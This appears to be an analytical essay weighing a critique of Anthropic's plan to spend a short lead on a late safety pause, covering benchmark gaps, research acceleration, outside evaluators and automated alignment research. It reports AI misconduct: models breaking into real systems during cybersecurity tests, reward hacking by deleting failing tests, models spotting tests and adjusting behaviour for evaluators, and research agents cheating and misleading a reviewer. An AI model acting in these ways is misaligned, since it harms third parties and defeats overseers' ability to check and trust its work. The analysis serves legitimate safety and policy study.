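Detailed plans seem to be rare. *AI 2040* argues that most AI policy proposals turn out not to work when someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who had worked on the scenario at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, wrote that they had seen better plans than Plan A, but none written up in such detail. Another commenter estimated that about five plans could compete with it.

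Still, it is odd to call Anthropic's strategy "fully laid out" when CA23 had to infer it from the company's conduct. *AI 2040* sketches a scenario in which a company tries a late pause and burns its lead. In Hamamoto's account of it, the US government first seeks a deal with China, but the talks fail because the Americans won't let Chinese inspectors into their data centers. The leading American company then reluctantly pauses just before AI takes over its research completely. Its competitors catch up and China closes in. The companies tell the president that they can give 20% of their computing power to safety research and still move comfortably faster than China, and AI goes back to building better AI.

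The scenario calls this "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". It predicts that small, hurried safety teams, overly optimistic about their own progress, would need much longer than a few months. Whether that is right depends on the research itself, but "better than Plan D" supports CA23's defence. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 40% for burning the lead and 25% for racing. If those were the only two options, the difference of fifteen percentage points would be a very good reason to prefer the late pause.

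They aren't the only two, however. CA23 describes the strategy as one of very few plans, so the natural comparison is with the other detailed plans, and Plan A scores much better. Plan A's weakness is that it puts its own chance of happening at 15% at most. The best argument for the strategy as a plan is probably that a single company can decide to pause, whereas it can't bring about a treaty.

### If misalignment hardly matters

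CA23 also allows that the strategy might be optimal if the risk of misalignment is negligible. This is a strange defence of a plan that includes a long pause for alignment research. If the next system will almost certainly do what its developers intend, the pause would take several months and achieve hardly anything, so the company would do better to skip it.

That would leave a race in which it matters who wins and what they do afterwards. A careful company might then want to win to prevent misuse, or to keep an authoritarian government from winning. CA23's point about the morals of people today is part of the same argument.

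Amodei has sometimes talked as though the risk were modest. So8res describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed AI could kill all humans, and Amodei answered that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Lifland reads Amodei's second essay as implying that the risk could become "very small" with the right choices and without much international coordination.

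The view that today's models pose little danger also has some outside support. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion, from October, of Anthropic's own August assessment. According to Mowshowitz, the review questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on what Anthropic had written. More importantly, the August report was about the models Anthropic had at the time, and the systems at the end of CA23's plan could still pose a high risk.

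Some people at Anthropic are more worried. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Trent regards such warnings as a kind of marketing. But if Hubinger means what he says, the risk is far from negligible, and the condition in CA23's defence fails by the estimate of one of the people best placed to judge.

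The strategy makes more sense if alignment is hard enough to need the pause but easy enough for a short pause to help. Mowshowitz says something similar about Anthropic in general. It looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but its approaches can solve them, while people who think the problems are far too hard for those approaches find the outlook grim for Anthropic and everyone else.

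### Are Anthropic's models better behaved?

CA23 thinks it obvious that Anthropic's models show less everyday misbehaviour than OpenAI's. A fair test would run both companies' newest models on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, and count how often each cheats, deceives its user or acts recklessly. The most recent evidence is less direct and doesn't make the difference look obvious.

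A week after CA23's post, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from both companies are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Cheating here means reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the job, as when a coding agent deletes failing tests. The finding is good news about both companies, but it doesn't particularly support CA23's claim that one is well ahead of the other, and a gap that was plain in the spring may have narrowed by now.

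Anthropic's record in cybersecurity tests is worse than "obviously" suggests. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests, in addition to the one at the UK's AI Security Institute. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the tests were connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people's programs could have downloaded it.

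Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined all four. The company judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

This judgement is harsher than the one in the letter to Congress that Calvin complained about, which blamed the misconfiguration. The two accounts can be partly reconciled. A burglar hired to test a bank's locks might break into the shop next door because he is sure it is part of the exercise. He may not want to rob anybody, but he has still done something badly wrong, and a sensible bank wouldn't hire him again without changing how he works. CA23's phrase "prosaically misaligned" covers this sort of recklessness, so the incidents count against the defence even if Claude's goals were fine.

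They don't show that OpenAI's models are better, since those models broke into Hugging Face. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). We can't rank the companies by number of incidents, because outsiders don't know how many tests each one ran or how hard it looked for problems. Four break-ins in ten thousand tests would be a better record than two in one thousand. Anthropic may have disclosed more incidents because it searched its records more thoroughly.

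If CA23 is right anyway and Claude is the better behaved of the two, that would help during a late pause, when Anthropic would depend on its model as a research assistant. A model that rarely cheats on small tasks is less likely to fake the results of an alignment experiment, although a capable enough model might behave well on small tasks and still cheat on important ones.

Anthropic is supposed to race up to the limit of what it can control and stop there. But in the four tests, control failed well short of any such limit because of an ordinary mistake in connecting computers. The strongest model a company can control in principle may therefore be much stronger than the strongest one it can control when its machines are misconfigured.

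### Does money buy influence over policy?

CA23's next defence is that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Anthropic does have access to policymakers. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) writes that when he worked at Anthropic, its policy team explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser, a sort of unofficial department of AI. He thinks it is on track to succeed, and quotes an Axios report from September that the Trump administration "now trusts Anthropic".

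A more concrete sign is the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. He said policymakers had asked what Anthropic's proposals would look like as legislation, so the company wrote a draft and shared it with a few congressional offices that had been working on the subject. Policymakers don't make such requests of most people with opinions about AI.

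It's less clear that this influence makes the law safer. Mowshowitz objects to the draft and to Anthropic offering such a weak text as a starting point as late as September. Compromise usually moves a bill away from what its sponsors first asked for, so he thinks the company was signalling that it could accept something even weaker. Cimino answered that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like in law, partly because ideas such as Amodei's on pacing were too new for the company to know whether they could become policy language.

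California's SB 53 is a better example for the defence. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in the law when regulation was very unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He blames other participants for the limits of the final text.

Vendrov is unhappy about Anthropic's influence even where it works. In his view, people at Anthropic will generally do whatever increases the organisation's power, provided it doesn't make them look like the bad guys. He thinks they sincerely want to be good in their own eyes and in the eyes of people they admire, and that they make serious sacrifices for it. But someone who shares his view would expect Anthropic to use its influence for safety mainly where doing so also helps its own position.

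An organisation may not need to sell anything to get a hearing. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit funded by donations, and Hamamoto notes that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Testifying is very different from drafting a bill, so this doesn't refute CA23. But it suggests that some of Anthropic's influence comes from knowing the subject, and that Anthropic would keep that influence if it were slower and poorer.

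Lifland's scores give a rough idea of how much policy influence might help the plan. If a company spends its lead without any regulation, he puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 40%. The next plan up adds domestic regulation and export controls, which lengthens the takeoff by about five months and raises that chance to 45%. An international slowdown would raise it to 72%. If commercial success gives Anthropic real influence in Washington, by far the most valuable way to use it would be to press for a treaty establishing that slowdown, which would make CA23's late pause unnecessary.

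### Have rivals become safer because of Anthropic?

Finally, CA23 argues that Anthropic has probably "counterfactually" improved some of its competitors' safety practices, meaning that without Anthropic the improvements would have happened later or not at all. Evidence that a rival did something after Anthropic did it is not enough to show this.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. These companies had been feuding for years and rarely agreed on anything, so their leaders were plainly responding to Amodei. But two weeks later, rahulxyz complained that the same companies had kept releasing record-breaking models.

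Embedded evaluators are a better test, because in this case a rival changed its behavior. These evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company, with much the same access as employees, and check whether its safety measures work as described. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other outside evaluators get less access and have less freedom to publish.

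Jurkovic and colleagues started METR's earlier review before the announcement and never got that level of access. Anthropic also had the right to redact any part of what they wrote or to block publication. It made no redactions, and METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers had to trust that the company had held back.

OpenAI followed Anthropic's announcement about a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The scheme includes more organisations than Anthropic's, but it would be somewhat more restrictive than METR's deal with Anthropic if OpenAI often asks for delays.

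The order of events is consistent with OpenAI following Anthropic. But a month is a short time to negotiate four agreements from scratch, so OpenAI had probably begun before 15 October. Both companies also had a reason to act regardless of what the other did, because their models had broken into other people's systems that summer and inviting outsiders in is a natural way to win back trust.

Anthropic could have influenced OpenAI even if the talks had already started. METR is a party to both arrangements, and an evaluator that has won good terms from one company can ask the next to match them. Amodei describes a similar mechanism, with job candidates in METR's role. OpenAI might also have been willing to let evaluators in but slow to sign until a competitor's announcement made waiting look bad.

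So it is fairly likely that Anthropic sped OpenAI up or improved the terms, but much less certain that OpenAI would have done nothing without Anthropic. CA23's "probably" seems about right if it covers both possibilities. It would help to know when OpenAI first discussed embedded access with METR and when it learned what Anthropic was about to offer.

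## How much of a lead would Anthropic have to spend?

CA23 writes that "the current situation suggests" a lead of less than a month, reasoning that Anthropic is barely ahead of its rivals now and so will be barely ahead when it reaches the strongest AI it can control. Public measurements support the claim about today's lead fairly well, but the forecast is less well supported because AI is changing the speed of AI research and outsiders can't see the companies' best models.

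Amodei's own figures are larger, but they are upper limits. He writes that American companies are usually at most a few months apart and, in the passage StanislavKrym quotes, that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic is usually two or three weeks ahead, Amodei and CA23 are both right.

A writer in an older discussion, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, has the same doubt. They are "particularly skeptical" that a careful company could get ahead of more reckless or more totalitarian ones, and can't see how racing to automate AI research makes sense for Anthropic unless it expects to get a lead.

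### Ahead of whom, and with which model?

A pause to spend a lead lasts until a company that hasn't paused catches up. If Anthropic pauses alone, that company will be OpenAI or Google. If every American company pauses, it will be a Chinese company, and on Amodei's figures catching up could take most of a year. CA23's estimate of less than a month is plausible only if Anthropic pauses alone.

Anthropic would pause because of what an internal model could do. The lead it could spend is therefore the gap between its best internal model and the best one inside OpenAI or Google, but outsiders mostly see the gap between the companies' products.

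### What the public scores show

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. It published a new version of this index on 27 October. Three weeks later came Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the firm's page on Anthropic's newest model, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, supplies the top score. Each company's best reported model scored as follows:

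| Company | 27 October | Mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 62 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon: 50 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 60 |

Anthropic was one point ahead of OpenAI in October and three points ahead in November. Google's best score rose ten points in three weeks, which probably reflects its release schedule more than three weeks of research. Anthropic's lead probably also reflects release timing more than research. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The next day, OpenAI's best model was presumably still GPT-6 Astra, eight points behind. A week later, the gap had narrowed to three points.

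Other tests produce a different order. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, so OpenAI led overall. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 had tied GPT-6 Astra for the top score, and that Gemini was the closest it had been to the frontier since February. They put Fable 5.1 at 166, two points higher than in Lee's report, a change as large as the overall gap Lee found between the companies.

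Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked the November models on 206 tasks from fields they consider most valuable, including chip design, alignment and recursive self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they call it bad at software engineering.

The most important ability for CA23's plan is AI research, where Anthropic may be further ahead than the overall scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, had six models do tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. The tasks came from only one organisation, and much of the work was writing and analysis, but it's still closer to research than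 most benchmarks are.

Cost could favour OpenAI. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 and takes about 44 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis' index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matches the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost. A company that automates its research will want to run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a slightly weaker but much cheaper model could get more done. However, customers' prices are only a rough guide to what the companies pay to run their models.

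### From points to weeks

How long a lead in points lasts depends on how fast the company behind is gaining points. OpenAI gained five points on Artificial Analysis' index between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was out by 23 October, so those five points took at least 25 days. If they took 25 days, Anthropic's three-point lead would last about 15 days at the same pace. If they took three months, it would last nearly eight weeks. So the index doesn't show whether Anthropic has more or less than a month.

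Epoch's index allows a tighter estimate, because METR used Anthropic's internal version of it to measure the company's progress. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. On Lee's figures, OpenAI led Anthropic by two points. If a point means about the same on both versions and the two companies improve equally fast, that lead equals 25 days at the new pace, compared with about seven weeks at the old one.

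These conversions assume steady progress and comparable tests. A company can gain several points by training for the kinds of tasks in the index without getting better at research. The last few points on a test may also take longer than the first few. Still, the November scores fit a lead of a few weeks much better than one of several months, and a month earlier there was hardly any lead.

### The models nobody outside can test

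METR's chart of Anthropic's progress included some unreleased models under code names. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models but scores that differed from those models' by 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay guesses that each pair is two versions of the same pretrained model, and calculates that the gap equals about three weeks of progress at the new pace. If the guess is right, an internal version and a product can differ by as much as Anthropic's apparent lead.

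Anthropic's lead can also be much larger than its released products suggest. The company held back its Mythos model for four months, and anyone comparing products during that time would have underestimated Anthropic. OpenAI and Google could be holding models back in the same way.

Anthropic doesn't know its true lead either. It can test its own unreleased models but has to guess at OpenAI's. METR has agreements with both companies and might be able to compare them, though confidentiality presumably keeps it from telling one about the other. This uncertainty makes it hard for Anthropic to time a pause that should end just before a rival catches up. If the lead is three weeks and the estimate of OpenAI's progress is off by three weeks, Anthropic could resume work on the first day of the pause or only after OpenAI had passed it.

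### How far behind are Chinese companies?

The available comparisons mostly cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of these are Chinese. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points, 12 behind Claude Opus 5.5, and reported that the gap had widened from 3 points. But it was introducing a new version of its index at the time that based 60% of the score on private test sets or held-out answers, so some of the widening may have come from tests that are harder to prepare for.

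Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier on cybersecurity. That gap is near the bottom of Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months. The commenter RogerDearnaley thinks Chinese companies are falling further behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is a cheap way to follow a leader but not to overtake it.

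The lead over China is probably at least six times the one CA23 describes. But Anthropic can't spend that lead alone, because OpenAI and Google are between Anthropic and China.

### What a month is worth

METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which are software tasks. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the newer, harder tasks.

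A lead of t months contains t/3.6 doublings. The leader's horizon is therefore longer than the rival's by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

The last column of this table shows the horizon a rival would have if the leader's were 27 hours.

| Lead | Factor | Rival's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.1 | 25 hours |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 22 hours |
| 6 weeks | 1.3 | 21 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
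| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |

With a month's lead, Anthropic would have a model that handles 27-hour tasks about as well as OpenAI's handles 22-hour ones, a difference few users would notice. With a year's lead, Anthropic could give its model three days' work when OpenAI could give its own only a morning's.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift both companies' models together, though, so it would affect the ratios in the table less than the hours.

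Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship is close to regular, so this is less of a concern when applying the formula to today's models.

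A bigger worry is that the horizons may not describe real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used a stricter standard of 80% success to compare extrapolations from METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own research. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts. If real horizons double more slowly, a month's lead is worth even less than a factor of 1.2.

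METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. A company could be months ahead at coding and have no lead in this sort of work, which alignment research also needs.

### Can Anthropic pull away?

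The best argument against CA23's forecast is that a small lead could grow. The leading company has the best AI, uses it for research, and so improves faster than anyone else. There is now some evidence that this feedback is strong at Anthropic.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main source on how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. 凤凰网 reports that METR investigated for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic's index scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress as a whole was roughly twice as fast, within a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible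 for perhaps 80% of the current speedup.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions are reasonable for a company that wants to keep its lead, however it plans to use that lead.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project used METR's figures to estimate that AI by itself is speeding up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives about the same figure. The estimate surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers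 in 2027, unless the companies deliberately slow down substantially.

Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires a much bigger speedup in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If AI improves only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of two to three. The easy improvements also run out sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

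If Anthropic alone had sped up, it would have gained 29 points in the year to October 2026 while a rival gained 15, and the rival would have needed another eleven months to make up the difference. No such gap appears in the public scores. Anthropic may have started the year behind, or it may be hiding a much stronger model, but the most likely explanation is that its rivals sped up too, through AI of their own or by buying more chips.

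If OpenAI follows the same path three weeks behind, it gets each new research tool three weeks after Anthropic does, and the lead stays at three weeks however fast progress becomes. Faster progress would widen the gap in capability. If horizons doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, a month's lead would mean horizons about 1.5 times as long. But a pause uses up calendar time, and Anthropic would still be only three weeks ahead.

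To gain time, Anthropic would need an advantage its rivals don't get soon afterwards, such as a research method that stays secret, much more computing power, or a model they can't match for a long while. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much such a model might help. The researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A rival limited to the older model would fall behind quickly on work like this. However, the study was a pilot with a single task, and OpenAI isn't limited to models as weak as Opus 4.6.

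CA23's forecast therefore holds up reasonably well. Faster research makes a lead of a few weeks more valuable without making it longer. Anthropic has had a year of faster research, and its rivals are still close.

### Did the six-week delay use up the lead?

If Anthropic had a 30-day lead and its late start on pretraining set it back six weeks, it should be 12 days behind by January. The critics would then have to explain why a company they describe as racing to build the strongest AI gave up its lead.

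Anthropic would lose less than the full six weeks, because other research doesn't have to wait for the pretraining run. Say a run starting in November would have taken three months. If the extra weeks of research make training 20% more efficient, a run starting in January would reach the same level in two and a half months, and Anthropic would recover about two of the six weeks. It can also keep improving its existing models in the meantime, since much of a model's ability comes from later stages of training. And the November model couldn't have sped up any research until it was ready.

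Lifland's estimate of two or three days would be at most a tenth of a 30-day lead. The true figure is probably between that and six weeks, and closer to the low end if ideas limit progress more than finished models do.

This makes the delay poor practice for spending the lead. To spend a month of lead on purpose, Anthropic would have to stop the research as well as the training run.

### What could lengthen or shorten it?

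The most effective way to lengthen the lead is for rivals to join the pause. Anthropic would have a few weeks if it paused alone, but if OpenAI, Google and the other American companies also paused, they would all have the 6 to 12 months by which they lead China. Irving's conditional pause is one way to arrange this, but Irving doubts that companies will find it easy to promise. They would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were really pausing, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

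Restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, as Amodei wants, could lengthen the lead over Chinese companies by leaving them less computing power for training and experiments. This could add months to a joint pause by the American companies. The controls would not lengthen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, which can buy the same chips, so they would not help if Anthropic paused alone.

Theft could shorten the lead abruptly. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace the best human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps even the weights. A Chinese company with only the recipe would still have to find the chips and train the model, but with the weights it could run the finished model within days.

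Anthropic delayed its pretraining in large part to protect the weights, so the delay may preserve more of its lead than it uses up. Suppose Anthropic leads China by nine months and would lose that whole lead if someone stole its best model. If the delay shortens the lead by the full six weeks, cutting the chance of theft by about 15 percentage points would make up for it. If the delay shortens the lead by only three days, a cut of about one point is enough. Better security probably does little for the lead over OpenAI, which already has a model almost as good.

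## Could a short pause make the next systems safe?

CA23's list of problems with "burning the lead at max-controllable AI" starts with the size of the lead. But even a long lead would help only if alignment research could achieve enough in that time. Anthropic would have to stop at about the right level of capability, and its AI would have to speed up the research that matters. People would have to be able to check the results, and any work that can't be sped up would have to fit into the pause. If any of these conditions isn't met, Anthropic could end the pause with no lead and no good reason to trust its next system.

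### Where does control end?

Nobody wants to find the limit of control by losing control of an AI, so developers have to estimate it from tests in which a failure does no harm. These tests are informative only if the model behaves in them as it would in real work.

Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a November lecture by Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He said that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they infer the evaluator is looking for. In the summer's cybersecurity tests, Claude mistook real systems for simulated ones. In both cases, the model's behaviour depends on whether it takes the situation to be real, and the developer can't be sure whether it does.

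Rare failures are hard to find even in a model that behaves the same in tests as in real use. If a model passes all N tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at the usual 95% confidence level. So after 3,000 passed tests, the model could still fail once in every thousand tasks. If a company then gave it a million research tasks during the pause, the model might fail a thousand times.

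Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, but these written traces are becoming less revealing. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

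The alternative is interpretability research, which tries to explain what a model does from the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Lindsey's team at Anthropic long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts that people can make sense of and working out how the parts interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and has had more success with tools that put a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

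Google DeepMind's researchers had made a similar change a year earlier (Smith et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*), so the difficulty isn't unique to Anthropic.

One of the new tools, the Jacobian lens, shows how such a readout can go wrong. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas has to identify Texas before it can answer Austin. The lens should show "Texas" partway through, although the model never writes it. To build the lens, researchers measure how small changes in the model's internal activity affect its later output, then average over a huge number of positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. Their improved version sorts the activity into groups, fits a separate lens to each and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. It finds intermediate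 steps more reliably than the original, but these results are preliminary. A monitor that catches most bad plans would be very useful in a pause, but a company also needs to know what the monitor misses to locate the limit of its control.

Even with perfect measurements, a company could overshoot the limit, because it discovers what a model can do after training it, and one training run might take it from well below the limit to well above. The limit also depends on how the company uses the model, since a thousand copies working for a week on the company's own code are harder to control than one copy answering a question. A sensible company would therefore stop short of the limit, although a larger margin would mean less help from its AI.

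### Which research can AI speed up?

AI is already very good at alignment research when a computer can score the result. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. People would be in the weaker model's position if they had to supervise a superintelligence.

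The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (score after training on correct answers − supervisor's score)

Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60%, and a strong model would score 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 70% when trained on the weak supervisor's answers, it has recovered half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In this example, the strong model would score 64.6% with the researchers' methods and 79.4% with the agents'.

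The agents had worked with very small models, and their methods did not always work elsewhere. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly. Still, a company in a pause would need results from the models it can study to carry over to a larger one it can't yet study, and they did not carry over in this test.

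A later experiment did better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Each team had up to 48 hours to develop methods, each limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For all ten, the leading method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

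Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose an idea. On average, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for the researchers.

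Some of the fixes probably had side effects. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These fixes passed the experiment's check for such damage because it could only reliably detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A company with three weeks left might easily accept a fix without having time to measure its side effects.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test much more like the plan CA23 describes, in which one model helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions and raised Opus's score on an automated audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

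This is the best evidence that a short pause could achieve something. A month is long enough for twelve such runs in a row, and a company could run many at once. But the stronger model was only two points ahead on Epoch's index, or about 25 days of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. Aligning a slightly stronger model is much easier than aligning one that is stronger than any model yet studied.

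The agents also need something to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each trial takes half an hour, one chip can run 1,440 trials in a month. If each takes three days, it can run only ten. More chips would allow more trials at once, but trials running at the same time couldn't build on each other's results.

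### Can anyone check the results?

At the end of a pause, Anthropic would want a safety case, a structured argument that its next system won't do serious harm. No benchmark can grade such an argument. If AI had done most of the research behind it, people would have to judge the work of a system they were controlling because they couldn't trust it.

The AI might mislead developers unintentionally. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding which lines of research deserve more resources. People make mistakes on these tasks too, but if developers train an AI to produce research that people approve of, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that reviewers don't notice.

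Such mistakes are especially dangerous when many studies share them. Suppose a safety case rests on ten studies, and each has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If the studies are independent, all ten will miss it about one time in ten million. If one model did all ten and the same blind spot causes every miss, all ten will miss it 20% of the time. In most fields, something eventually fails, and researchers discover the mistake and try again. A mistake about whether a superintelligence is safe might be discovered too late to try again.

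The agents in both experiments also cheated occasionally. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating, and it flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent had re-run the same model to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the cheats became a winning method.

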